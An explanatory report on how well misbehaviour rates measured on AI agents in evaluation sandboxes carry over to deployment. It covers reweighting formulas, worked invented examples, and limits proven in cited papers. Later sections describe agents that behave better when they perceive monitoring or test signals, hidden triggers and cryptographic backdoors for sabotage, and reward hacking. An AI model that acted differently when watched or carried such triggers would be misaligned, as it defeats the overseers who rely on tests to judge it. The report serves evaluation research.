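# Transferring AI agent behaviour estimates from evaluation sandboxes to deployment

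## Behaviour estimates, sandboxes and deployment

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight, calling software tools, creating files, acting on websites or handing work to other agents. Before releasing an agent, developers commonly test it in a sandbox, a controlled environment where it acts on simulated or isolated systems, and count how often it does something it should not, such as opening files outside its permissions. They want to know how often it will do the same in deployment, meaning real use inside the developer's company or by outside users. Using an estimate from one setting for another, under stated assumptions about how the two differ, is called transport.

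A new agent has no record in real use, so the decision to release it relies on test results. So does a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of use. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" in which performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Outsiders have even less evidence. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 deployed agents, found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. When a sandbox estimate is available, people will be tempted to rely on it heavily.

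### What a sandbox run yields

This section uses the vocabulary of *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial, or run. A run produces a transcript, the complete record of outputs and tool calls, and an outcome, the final state of the environment. The two can disagree, as when a flight-booking agent announces a booking at the end of its transcript but the database holds no reservation. A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, then scores the transcript, the outcome or both. The choice matters for misbehaviour because an agent that opens a forbidden file and closes it again leaves evidence in the transcript but not in the outcome.

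A sandbox test always evaluates a model together with its harness, the software that feeds it inputs and carries out its tool calls. If the deployed product runs the same model in a different harness, the sandbox estimate is, strictly speaking, for a different agent.

Agents also vary from run to run on the same task, so evaluators make many runs and report a proportion. The misbehaviour rate is the share of runs or conversations in which a defined unwanted behaviour occurs. It is the simplest kind of behavioural parameter, a number that describes how an agent acts. It is easy to quote with too little detail. Schwartz and Waters (2026) complain in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that a bare "11% hallucination rate" doesn't specify what the 11% is a share of, or which users and conditions it applies to. They compare most AI evaluation to a clinical trial without the epidemiology that should follow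 it.

### A constructed example

The figures below are invented. An agent does office work for a company. Its permitted scope is the list of files, accounts and commands it may use, and any action outside that scope counts as a violation. The developer runs the agent 2,000 times in a sandbox, on 1,000 ordinary tasks and 1,000 tasks that it cannot complete as stated, for instance because they require a file outside its scope. After release, reviewers read the first 400 sessions and find 2 violations. After they have read 2,000 sessions, the total is 4.

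| Setting | Kind of task | Runs or sessions | Violations | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Ordinary | 1,000 | 2 | 0.20% | 0.02% to 0.72% |
| Sandbox | Uncompletable | 1,000 | 18 | 1.8% | 1.1% to 2.8% |
| Sandbox | All | 2,000 | 20 | 1.0% | 0.6% to 1.5% |
| Deployment, first 400 | All | 400 | 2 | 0.50% | 0.06% to 1.8% |
| Deployment, to 2,000 | Ordinary | 1,900 | 3 | 0.16% | 0.03% to 0.46% |
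| Deployment, to 2,000 | Uncompletable | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| Deployment, to 2,000 | All | 2,000 | 4 | 0.20% | 0.05% to 0.51% |

The headline violation rate in the sandbox is 1.0% per session, compared with 0.2% in deployment. This difference is large enough to change a decision. Over 100 independent sessions, the chance of at least one violation is 63% at the sandbox rate and 18% at the deployment rate.

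A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from one set of data. If someone repeated the experiment many times and used the exact binomial method, as in the table, at least 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true value. The interval accounts only for random sampling variation.

The table shows that limit. The sandbox interval runs from 0.6% to 1.5%, and the deployment rate falls well below it. The arithmetic is correct, but the interval applies only to further runs of the same half-and-half suite. The first 400 deployment sessions are too few to distinguish the two rates, because their interval includes both the sandbox's 1.0% and the eventual 0.2%.

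Even within the sandbox, there are two quantities to estimate. *New Report*, an overview by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of its guidance on evaluation statistics, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second needs a wider interval because chance partly determined which questions were chosen, so two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population. For the constructed agent, running 2,000 different tasks once each would give a much more precise estimate of accuracy on the population than running 100 tasks 20 times each. The table assumes independent runs. This population still includes only tasks that resemble the test, and tasks in deployment may not resemble it.

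The table also relies on every label being correct, which is optimistic at rates this low. A grader that wrongly flags one clean run in 1,000 would add about 2 false violations to the sandbox's 20 and about 2 to deployment's 4.

A behaviour estimate need not be a plain rate. An evaluator can instead fit a model of how the agent chooses and report its coefficients. In the simplest version, p is the probability of a violation, u is 1 for an uncompletable task and 0 for an ordinary one, and

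log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·u.

The sandbox counts give b ≈ 2.2, so the odds of a violation are about nine times higher when the agent cannot complete the task. The deployment counts give b ≈ 1.9, but this estimate depends on a single violation, and its approximate 95% interval runs from below 0 to above 4. A coefficient is useful because it describes how the agent responds to a situation, and that response may stay the same when the situation becomes rarer, though this is not guaranteed. NIST fits generalised linear mixed models, which are related but richer and also estimate the difficulty of each question, to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. However, those results are answers to test questions, and modelling them is different from modelling an agent's choice to leave its scope.

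Some methods for combining sandbox and deployment data are Bayesian. A prior is a probability distribution for a quantity before considering the data. For the deployment rate, the developer might centre the prior on the sandbox result and make it narrower the more they trust the sandbox. The posterior is the distribution for the same quantity after considering the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior at each possible rate by the probability of the data at that rate, then rescales the results to sum to one. With 2 violations in 400 sessions, the prior still strongly influences the posterior.

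### Why the deployment rate can differ

The question is when "x violations in n sandbox runs" supports the inference "this rate in real use". According to *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), a careful version states that, in a given sandbox and under listed assumptions, the system showed some property over the scenarios actually run, with a stated uncertainty. The result supports a claim about deployment only as far as the assumptions justify it. Those assumptions cover, among other things, whether the sandbox reproduces the channels that matter, which events the tests included, and what justifies extending the result to the target setting. Under the paper's weakest-link rule, a deployment claim can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. This rule can disqualify a claim, but forecasting the deployment rate from a sandbox rate of 1.0% also requires knowing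 how the settings differ. For a misbehaviour rate, the differences to worry about are the context mix, the environment, and whether the agent thinks it is being tested.

The context mix is the proportions in which different kinds of task and situation occur. In the constructed example, uncompletable tasks make up 50% of sandbox runs but only 5% of deployment sessions. Within each kind of task, the violation rates in the two settings are roughly equal, though this comparison rests on few violations. Most of the drop from 1.0% to 0.2% therefore comes from the mix, and reweighting the sandbox results to the deployment proportions would remove that part of the difference.

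*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, observes that evaluators often select prompts because they are likely to elicit failures, and that test suites can be too narrow to include the uses that trigger misbehaviour in a new model. A skewed suite is the right tool for finding rare failures, but its average failure rate may not match the rate in deployment because it depends on proportions the tester chose. Leaving a situation out of the suite altogether is a worse problem, because reweighting cannot supply a rate for it.

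Misbehaviour rates also vary over the course of a deployment. In the ChatGPT traffic that Williams and colleagues analysed, they often varied more within one model's deployment than they changed when the next model replaced it. Changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, make that comparison harder to interpret. Still, a single "deployment rate" is at best an average over some period.

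With the right tasks in the right proportions, the sandbox must still respond to the agent as real systems would. Environment fidelity is how closely the tools, data and responses of a test environment match those of deployment. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) contains an unusually frank account of getting this wrong. During piloting, the study's sandbox returned incorrect results in four ways, none of which raised an error:

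- A query in unrecognised syntax came back empty, as if no record matched.
- A misspelled field name cancelled the filter, so the agent received the entire database and carried on as though it had filtered it.
- Every portfolio reference produced the same plausible figures, which left the agent no way to detect its own errors.
- Records sat in a fixed order, so a widened query returned only the fifty most compliant ones, and the agent could not reach out-of-scope records whatever it tried.

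The fixed order of the records is the most troubling of these because it made the agent look well behaved. It completely eliminated one of the study's measures of misbehaviour, and no failing test revealed the problem. The researchers found it by looking for ways their instrument might be biased in the agent's favour. They discarded 51 runs in total.

Simulated people are another source of error. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues, who compared language models playing the customer in retail service tasks with real participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the simulator. Agents did worse with simulated users than with real ones on challenging tasks, and better on moderately difficult ones. Misbehaviour might respond differently from success rates. But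 if the direction of the error can depend on the difficulty of the task, a developer cannot assume that a sandbox figure is too high, or that it is too low.

The error can be large. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues used the model to re-run the latest turn of real past conversations. They predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 and measured 35.2 after release. Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns credit without doing the task as intended. They attribute the gap mainly to differences between the test environment and production, and much less to any change in what users were asking.

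Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, whether or not it acts on the difference. Bengio and colleagues note that it has become more common for models to make this distinction. If an agent acts on it, the sandbox rate can be wrong even when every task and tool is a faithful copy. The 18 violations in 1,000 would then give a rate for uncompletable tasks that look like tests, which are rare in deployment. More sandbox runs would narrow the interval around that rate but wouldn't correct the error.

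The remedies also conflict. A skewed task mix or crude tools can show the agent that it is being tested, because real offices don't have databases that never return an error, or tasks that are impossible half the time. The developer could make the suite look more like ordinary work, but the estimate would then be less precise. At a violation rate of 0.2%, 2,000 runs on only ordinary tasks would yield about 4 violations, giving an interval whose upper end is roughly ten times its lower end.

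## When a sandbox estimate holds in deployment: the theory

Reasons why a sandbox estimate might fail in deployment are easier to list than conditions under which it would hold. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, found the same imbalance across the experimental sciences. They wrote that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", partly because an explicit assumption invites criticism. Their theory of transportability sets out assumptions that, if true, justify applying an experimental result from one population to another. Their examples are mostly medical, so the theory needs some adapting for AI agents, but its central formula is short.

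### The transport formula

In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and someone wants to know its average effect in New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect on people of a given age in both cities, the answer is the average of the Los Angeles effects, weighted by the share of New Yorkers in each age group. Demographers have made this correction, called standardisation, for about a century, and Pearl and Bareinboim worked out when it is valid.

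For an agent, contexts take the place of age groups. A context x is a kind of task or situation. Write r_s(x) and r_d(x) for the violation rates in that context in the sandbox and in deployment, and p_s(x) and p_d(x) for the shares of runs or sessions that fall in it. The overall deployment rate is then

r_d = Σ r_s(x) · p_d(x),

summed over all contexts. The formula holds under two conditions. Invariance means that, within each context, the agent commits violations equally often in both settings, so r_d(x) = r_s(x). Coverage means that every context that occurs in deployment also occurs in the sandbox.

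In the constructed example of the office agent, the sandbox rates were 0.2% on ordinary tasks and 1.8% on uncompletable ones, and ordinary tasks made up 95% of deployment. The formula gives

0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 1.8% = 0.28%.

The reweighted rate is much closer to the observed 0.2% than the crude 1.0% is, but it is imprecise. Its standard error is about 0.14 percentage points, half the estimate itself, because ordinary tasks now carry 95% of the weight and the sandbox recorded only two violations on them. Four violations on those tasks would have raised the forecast to 0.47%, and none would have lowered it to 0.09%.

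Frattini, Torkar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods*, tested such corrections in a simulation where they knew the true benefit. They simulated 1,000 programmers and an AI tool whose benefit averaged 16.7 but was smaller for more experienced people, and they made inexperienced people more likely to join the experiment. Over 50 repetitions, a simple comparison of people with and without the tool greatly overestimated the benefit. Two transport methods did far better, and the middle half of each method's estimates contained the true value. The first weights participants by the inverse of their chance of taking part. It was much less stable, because a few people from a rarely sampled group can dominate the result. The second, which fits a model of the outcome and averages its predictions over the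 target population, was more accurate. The conditions were favourable to both methods because only experience altered the benefit.

### What invariance assumes

Invariance is a causal claim, which Pearl and Bareinboim make explicit with a selection diagram. The diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect and a square node pointing at every variable whose mechanism might differ between the sandbox and deployment. For the office agent, it could have arrows to the violation from the kind of task, the tools' responses and the agent's belief about being monitored. The remedy depends on which variables the square nodes point at.

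| Square node points to | What differs between the settings | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of task | The context mix | Reweight by kind of task |
| Tool responses | How the tools behave | Record the responses and include them in the context |
| Belief about monitoring | Whether the agent thinks anyone is watching | Include the belief in the context, which requires a measure of it |
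| The violation itself | The agent's conduct, for a reason outside the diagram | Nothing by reweighting |

Whether an estimate can be transferred depends mostly on which square nodes the evaluator leaves out. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) explains that a missing node stands for the assumption that the same causal mechanism operates in both populations. An evaluator who put a square node on every variable could not transfer any estimates, because they would not have assumed that any mechanism was shared.

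Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of context variables S-admissible if, once we know their values, the outcome is independent of the square nodes. The transport formula is valid if the evaluator observes such a set and running the agent does not affect it. A poor choice of variables can therefore make the formula invalid even when the agent is perfectly consistent.

One way to choose badly is to use a proxy. Suppose the Los Angeles trial had recorded language skill instead of age, although age determines how people respond. New Yorkers may be much older or younger than Angelenos with the same language skill, so the effect at each skill level can differ between the cities. An evaluator could make the same mistake by sorting sessions by request length. Suppose 80% of long requests are uncompletable in the sandbox, but only 10% are in deployment. If the agent's violation rate is 0.2% on completable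 requests and 1.8% on uncompletable ones in both settings, its rate on long requests would be 1.48% in the sandbox and 0.36% in deployment.

Conditioning on more variables doesn't always help. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* describes a case in which conditioning on a variable destroys S-admissibility, because the setting affects that variable and a hidden cause affects both it and the outcome. User interruptions could be such a variable. Users may interrupt more readily in real work than in a test, and hidden difficulty may cause both interruptions and violations. Interrupted sessions would then differ in difficulty between the settings even if sessions as a whole did not.

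Contexts that depend partly on the agent's own conduct, such as the number of permission requests refused so far in a session, need different weights. Pearl and Bareinboim show that a variable affected by the treatment must be weighted by its distribution in the target population under that treatment. Here, that is the distribution the new agent would produce in deployment, so logs of its predecessor may give the wrong weights.

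The evaluator cannot always determine the right causal diagram from the data. In the language-skill example, two diagrams fit the same measurements but require different formulas. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) proposes a Bayesian method for finding an S-admissible set without a known diagram. With this method, the evaluator might not need to draw one, but would still need to measure the right variables.

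### Missing contexts and unknown shares

Where coverage fails, the formula lacks a violation rate for the situations missing from the sandbox. Frattini and colleagues point out that no statistical method can recover an effect in a group that had no chance of entering the experiment. Formal proofs that testing alone cannot establish safety start from the same gap. Even a small gap matters when violations are rare. If 1% of deployment sessions involve a situation that the sandbox lacked, the office agent's overall violation rate could be anywhere from 0.28%, if it never commits a violation there, to 1.28%, if it always does.

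The deployment shares are also a problem before release, because the developer has no deployment data yet. The developer can use a range instead of a single forecast. If the developer expects uncompletable tasks to make up between 2% and 10% of sessions, the formula gives rates between 0.23% and 0.36%.

*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to harder cases, including those with no exact transport formula. The method returns an interval for the target quantity rather than a yes-or-no verdict on whether it is transportable. It assumes that the analyst knows which mechanisms may differ and can bound how far they shift. In tests on synthetic data and one ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true value when the bound was wide enough to cover the actual shift. Justifying that bound would be the main difficulty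 in applying the method to agents.

### Splitting the gap

Once deployment data arrive, a developer can ask how much of the difference between the two rates came from each source. Adding and subtracting Σ r_s(x) · p_d(x) gives

r_d − r_s = Σ r_s(x)[p_d(x) − p_s(x)] + Σ p_d(x)[r_d(x) − r_s(x)].

The sum containing p_d(x) − p_s(x) is the part due to context mix, and the sum containing r_d(x) − r_s(x) is the part due to changed behaviour within contexts. For the office agent, the total difference is −0.80 percentage points, of which the mix accounts for −0.72 and behaviour for −0.08. The behaviour part equals the error left after reweighting, 0.20% minus 0.28%. It includes any effect of unfaithful tools as well as any change in the agent's dispositions. Most of the error that Williams and colleagues found in their GPT-5.4 forecast belonged to the behaviour part.

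The split between mix and behaviour depends on the choice of weights. It is equally correct to multiply the change in mix by the deployment rates and the change in behaviour by the sandbox shares, which attributes −0.38 points to mix and −0.42 to behaviour. The two splits differ mostly because of uncompletable tasks, where the violation rate fell from 1.8% to 1.0%. That fall has a weight of 5% under deployment shares and 50% under sandbox shares, and the 1.0% is a single violation in 100 sessions. A developer checking a reweighted forecast should weight the change in behaviour by deployment shares, because the behaviour part then equals the forecast's error.

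The two parts can also cancel each other out. A sandbox with too many difficult tasks could produce the same overall rate as deployment if the agent behaves better when watched. Matching overall rates are therefore weak evidence of invariance.

### Why a coefficient may carry over when a rate does not

The transport formula makes no assumption about how the violation rate changes from one context to the next, so it cannot give a rate for a context that the sandbox lacked. Pearl and Bareinboim note that stronger assumptions about the form of a relationship allow results to be transported in more cases. A model of how the agent chooses is one such assumption.

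Suppose that an agent is less likely to leave its permitted scope when it expects someone to notice. Let p, without a subscript, be the probability of detection that the agent perceives, and let v be the probability of a violation, with

log(v / (1 − v)) = −2 − 4p.

Each increase of 0.1 in p cuts the odds of a violation by about a third. In a closely monitored sandbox where the agent perceives p = 0.9, the log-odds are −5.6 and the violation rate is 0.37%. In a deployment where it perceives p = 0.2, the log-odds are −2.8 and the rate is 5.7%, about fifteen times higher, although the coefficients are still −2 and −4. Reweighting would fail because no sandbox run took place at p = 0.2, but someone who knew the coefficients could still calculate the deployment rate.

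That calculation needs the whole distribution of p in deployment, not just its average. If the agent perceived p = 0.2 in half of its sessions and p = 0.9 in the other half, the overall rate would be 3.1%. At the average value, p = 0.55, the model gives 1.5%.

The evaluator must also learn the coefficients from somewhere, and a sandbox that never varies p cannot supply them. At p = 0.9, it yields a single violation rate, and many pairs of coefficients reproduce that rate exactly:

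| Intercept | Coefficient on p | Rate at p = 0.9 | Rate at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5.6 | 0 | 0.37% | 0.37% |
| −3.8 | −2 | 0.37% | 1.5% |
| −2.0 | −4 | 0.37% | 5.7% |
| −0.2 | −6 | 0.37% | 20% |

A million more runs at p = 0.9 would not help us choose between these rows. The coefficient is not identifiable, meaning that the available evidence does not rule out other values. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on interpreting the internal workings of language models, make the general point that we can identify only what varies in the data. If sentiment and topic always change together in a set of texts, no method can separate their effects. Similarly, an evaluator who removed the monitoring notices and made the tasks more realistic at the same time could not separate the effects of those two changes.

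A little variation in p is not enough either. With 1,000 runs at p = 0.85 and 1,000 at p = 0.95, the standard error of the coefficient would be about 7.5, nearly twice the coefficient. With 1,000 runs each at p = 0.2 and p = 0.9, the standard error would be about 0.8.

Even a precise coefficient carries over to deployment only under further assumptions. The log-odds must stay linear between the values tested and those in deployment. In a simulation by Frattini and colleagues, a regression that assumed a linear relationship still overestimated the benefit because the true relationship was curved. The evaluator must also know p, and can set the actual level of monitoring more easily than the agent's perception of it. Finally, the agent must follow a reasonably stable rule of this kind.

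This problem is a version of what economists call the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that statistical relationships observed under one government policy can break down under another, because people change their expectations and therefore their behaviour. This is a reason to estimate things that don't change with policy, such as people's preferences. For the agent, monitoring is the policy, p is the expectation, and the 0.37% rate is the relationship that breaks down. A developer who relaxed monitoring because the measured rate was low could lower p and so invalidate the measurement. Further training or a new harness could also change the coefficients.

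### Chains of evidence

A decision to release an agent usually rests on a chain of inferences, from the sandbox to the product, from the product's violations to those that human reviewers miss, and from those to actual harm. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that good evidence for each inference does not guarantee good evidence for the whole chain. The paper is about projectibility, or whether a particular extension from observed to unobserved cases is warranted.

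The term comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined before some time t fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green. It also fits the hypothesis that they are "grue", meaning green if first examined before t and blue if first examined later. The two hypotheses predict different colours for the next emerald, but the observations so far fit both. Similarly, the sandbox rate fits all four pairs of coefficients, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

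Reynolds proposes an audit that describes both ends of each link by five fields: the object under evaluation, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If the end of one link differs from the start of the next in any field, the argument needs a separate bridge. Which gaps need bridging depends on the claim. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is stopped partway through a cyberattack test by its token budget, a cap on how much text it may process. The cap invalidates the test as a measure of the agent's general capacity for cyberattacks, but not as a measure of that model with that software and that budget. In the second case, the cap matters only when someone applies the result elsewhere.

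Reynolds illustrates a failed join with an invented legal research product. Its underlying model answers 90% of test questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in its drafts. Both figures can be true while 20% of the final memos are defective because the product overlooked a controlling case, since neither study measured omissions. In a similar real case, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools retrieved text from trusted databases, but Magesh and colleagues later measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

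A chain can fail even when all five fields match. Suppose a benchmark score B predicts defects D in drafts, and reviewers catch 90% of defects on average. Predicting the final outcome Z from B requires the probability of Z given both D and B, but the review study estimates only the probability of Z given D. The second probability can replace the first if B adds no information about Z once D is known. The replacement can fail if the highest-scoring systems make subtler mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. Likewise, a catch rate measured on clumsy violations in a sandbox could overstate the protection against a more capable agent.

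Averages can also hide information needed for the next link. In one released dataset that Reynolds examines, adding irrelevant text to benchmark questions changed the average score by a median of 0.7 percentage points across 32 comparisons. Across the same comparisons, the average absolute change per question had a median of 6.8 points. If the office agent's developer published only the 1.0% average, nobody else could apply the transport formula, which requires the rate in each context.

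Deployment data do not necessarily support the unsupported steps in the chain of inference from benchmark to deployment. Reynolds argues that when a firm measures one fixed product on its own cases, the result replaces that inference rather than confirming it. The developer learns about this agent from the 4 violations in 2,000 real sessions, but can learn little from a single comparison about whether the sandbox would predict the next agent's behaviour. The audit depends on its user describing the links in the chain in enough detail and knowing what might alter the result. It identifies unsupported steps but does not estimate how much error they introduce.

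The weakest-link rule of Singh and colleagues takes over once the links do form a chain. An evaluator lists every kind of evidence whose failure would by itself invalidate a deployment claim D, and grades each one as absent, weak, moderate or strong. The grade of the claim can be no higher than

L(D) = min e(d),

where e(d) is the grade for evidence of kind d and the minimum runs over the list. Unclear evidence counts as absent. Singh and colleagues apply the rule to a hypothetical evaluation of agents in WebArena and ToolSandbox, two test environments with simulated websites and tools. Full records and repeatable tasks earn strong grades for observability and reproducibility. However, nothing in the evaluation shows that permission controls would contain an agent with access to real accounts, so the support for "safe on real accounts" is absent. A narrower claim, that the agent completes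 tasks with the sandbox's tools and permissions, survives.

The rule is useful in practice because it shows that running more tasks would not raise that grade. It assumes that the evaluator has listed every necessary kind of evidence and graded each correctly. Singh and colleagues stress that the grades only rank the evidence and give no probability of safety, and that strong grades throughout would not prove the evidence sufficient. The lowest grade is an upper limit on the strength of the overall claim because weaknesses can accumulate. If a claim needed three independent assumptions, each with an 80% probability of holding, the probability that all three held would be only 51%.

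### Training agents to be predictable

These methods take the agent as given. In *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025) instead propose training the agent so that its behaviour in a test predicts its performance in deployment. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by rewarding good results. "Evaluation-aware" refers to the training objective, not to an agent's awareness that it is being tested.

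The policy runs through a small set of test scenarios, rather like a driving test, and an evaluator uses the results to forecast its return, or total reward, from various starting points in deployment. Training then maximises

average return − β × average squared forecasting error,

where β sets the price of being unpredictable. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that, if the evaluator stays fixed, increasing β never increases the forecasting error but never increases the return either. Predictability may therefore cost performance. To reduce that cost, they train the evaluator alongside the policy, so that the forecasts adapt to the policy as well as the reverse. In experiments on three simple video games and three simulated control tasks, they report lower forecasting error with competitive returns.

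The method requires access to the deployment environment during training, because it compares each forecast with returns obtained there. Access is easy when the deployment environment is itself a simulation. For an office agent, it would require either real sessions with an unfinished agent or a simulator faithful enough to replace them, and it would again be uncertain how well the simulator matched deployment. The method also penalises only forecasting error, so an agent whose violations were frequent but fully predictable would incur no penalty.

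## What testing alone cannot establish: proofs and models of strategic agents

Invariance and coverage are both claims about deployment, so an evaluator with only sandbox results cannot confirm either. Several recent papers formalize this limit as theorems about how wrong an estimate can be. Others model what a misaligned agent, one with aims its developers would not endorse, would do if it behaved as though it were trying to pass the evaluation.

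### Two agents with the same test results

Two versions of the office agent could behave identically unless a session contains a particular trigger, such as a certain client's name. When the trigger appears, the first version carries on as normal and the second always leaves its permitted scope. If no test contains the trigger, no analysis of the test results can distinguish the two versions.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how large an error this can cause. In a black-box evaluation, the evaluator sees only the agent's inputs and outputs. The bound uses four quantities:

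- m is the number of independent test runs.
- ε is the largest share of test runs that contain the trigger.
- δ is the smallest share of deployment sessions that contain it.
- L is the difference in average loss between triggered and normal behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1.

For at least one of the two agents, any estimate of deployment loss from those runs has an expected absolute error of at least

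(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The factor (1 − ε)^m is the chance that all m runs miss the trigger when each run has probability ε of containing it. If they all miss it, the data look the same for both agents, although their true losses differ by at least δL. The best single estimate is then halfway between the two losses, which is wrong by at least δL/2 for either agent. The same reasoning would therefore support a constant of one half, so one quarter is cautious.

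Suppose the trigger appears in 1 test run in 10,000 and in 5% of deployment sessions, and each violation counts as a loss of 1. Then ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.05 and L = 1. With m = 2,000 runs, (1 − ε)^m is 0.82, so the expected error is at least 0.0125 × 0.82, or about 1.0 percentage point. If neither agent commits a violation without the trigger, the dangerous one has an 82% chance of showing no violations in testing. The 95% confidence interval from that result would run from 0 to 0.18%, while the agent's violation rate in deployment would be 5%.

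More runs help. The trigger would first appear after 10,000 runs on average, and about 30,000 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But evaluators don't know ε, so they can't tell when they have done enough runs. For small test suites, where mε is at most 1/6, Srivastava simplifies the bound to 5δL/24, or about 0.21δL.

Srivastava also considers an evaluator who chooses each test based on earlier answers. The proof scatters the triggers with a hash function, so every query is equally likely to hit one, whatever the evaluator chooses. The abstract gives a minimum error of δL/16 for this case, but the theorem proves a bound of (εL/4)(1 − mε), which contains ε in place of δ. In this construction the trigger is as rare in deployment as in testing, and with the figures above the guaranteed error is only 0.002 percentage points. The theorem does not show that adaptive testing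 would miss a trigger that is common in deployment.

Another result uses cryptography to cover common triggers. Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key. If a model contains such a function and the deployment environment holds the key, every deployment input can be a trigger while an evaluator with realistic computing power finds none. This describes sabotage better than ordinary office work, because someone has to build the function into the model and supply the key.

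### Overlap and indistinguishability

Liu's *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* applies the two-agent argument to histories, the sequences of events that an agent encounters. An unsafe agent can behave like a safe one on every history the evaluator can reach and fail on the rest. If the evaluator has probability ε of reaching the histories where the agent fails, reliable detection takes at least on the order of 1/ε episodes. Liu concludes that tests remain useful for debugging and for estimating risk over the situations tested, but that certifying deployment also requires a bridge assumption, a premise linking the tested histories to those in deployment.

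How much testing a bridge requires depends on overlap. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study an evaluator who knows the target environments and wants to estimate a model's average performance in all of them from one set of tests. Reweighting works, and the number of runs needed for a given precision grows roughly in proportion to

Σ p_d(x)² / p_s(x),

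where p_s and p_d are again the shares of each context in testing and deployment. The sum is 1 when the two mixes are identical. For the office agent, with uncompletable tasks at 50% of sandbox runs and 5% of deployment sessions, it is 1.8, a modest price. For the trigger above it is 26, and it becomes infinite if the sandbox never contains the trigger. When several target environments have nothing in common, the evaluator must in effect test each one separately.

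Wu and colleagues show that claims about every possible input are much harder to support by testing, because a model's errors can be concentrated on the few inputs that nobody tries. For circuits with n-bit inputs and yes-or-no outputs, distinguishing a perfect circuit from one that is wrong on M inputs can take on the order of 2^n/M queries, even when the evaluator knows a limit on the circuit's size. With 40-bit inputs and 1,000 errors, that is about a billion queries. An evaluator can therefore hope to support "at most 0.5% of sessions like these contain a violation", but not "the agent never opens the payroll file, whatever the request".

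An agent that responds to signs of being tested is a special case of the trigger problem. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers agents whose behaviour depends on any signal correlated with the evaluation, including the style of the prompts. A perfect record then narrows the possible agents only to those that comply under that test, some of which behave differently elsewhere. This holds whether the dependence is strategic or merely a failure to generalise, because the two look the same within the test. To show that such an agent can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, which complied perfectly when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and diverged when the signal was only implicit.

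### What would restore the inference

Each term in Srivastava's bound offers a way to reduce the error. The evaluator can raise ε by making the sandbox more like deployment, which takes more runs and requires some idea of which situations matter. The developer can lower δ by restricting the product to uses that the tests covered, or lower L by removing access to files the agent does not need. Either restriction makes the product less useful, and limits on access also require separate evidence that they work.

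Another approach is to assume that invariance holds for the agent. If it does, and no context is more than k times as common in deployment as in the sandbox, the overall deployment rate is at most k times the sandbox rate. For the office agent, k is 1.9, so a sandbox rate of 1.0% caps the deployment rate at 1.9%. For the hidden trigger, k is 500, which makes the cap useless. Sandbox results cannot confirm that invariance holds.

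White-box evidence comes from inside the model. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and flags when it appears to be in the triggered state. Srivastava corrects the flagged share for the probe's mistakes:

triggered share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

If a probe with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate flags 1.5% of deployment inputs, the estimated share of triggered inputs is 0.56%. The developer needs access to the model's internals, a sample of deployment inputs and the probe's error rates. Sensitivity is hard to measure because a developer who has never found the trigger has no triggered examples to test the probe on.

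Srivastava then estimates the whole deployment loss from probe readings, but the correction for the loss in each state is wrong. For example, if a probe is right 90% of the time in both states, the trigger appears in 10% of inputs, and the loss is 1 when triggered and 0 otherwise, the formula gives a triggered loss of about 0.56 instead of 1. The sample sizes derived from the formula are therefore unreliable.

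Developers could also try to remove the agent's ability to respond to whether it is in a test or in deployment. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows that the gap between test and deployment behaviour is bounded by the information about the setting in the internal representations that drive the agent's decisions. In a simple version, if the best possible classifier could identify the setting from those representations 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, the two violation rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. With a sandbox rate of 0.2%, that bound would still allow a deployment rate of up to 10.2%.

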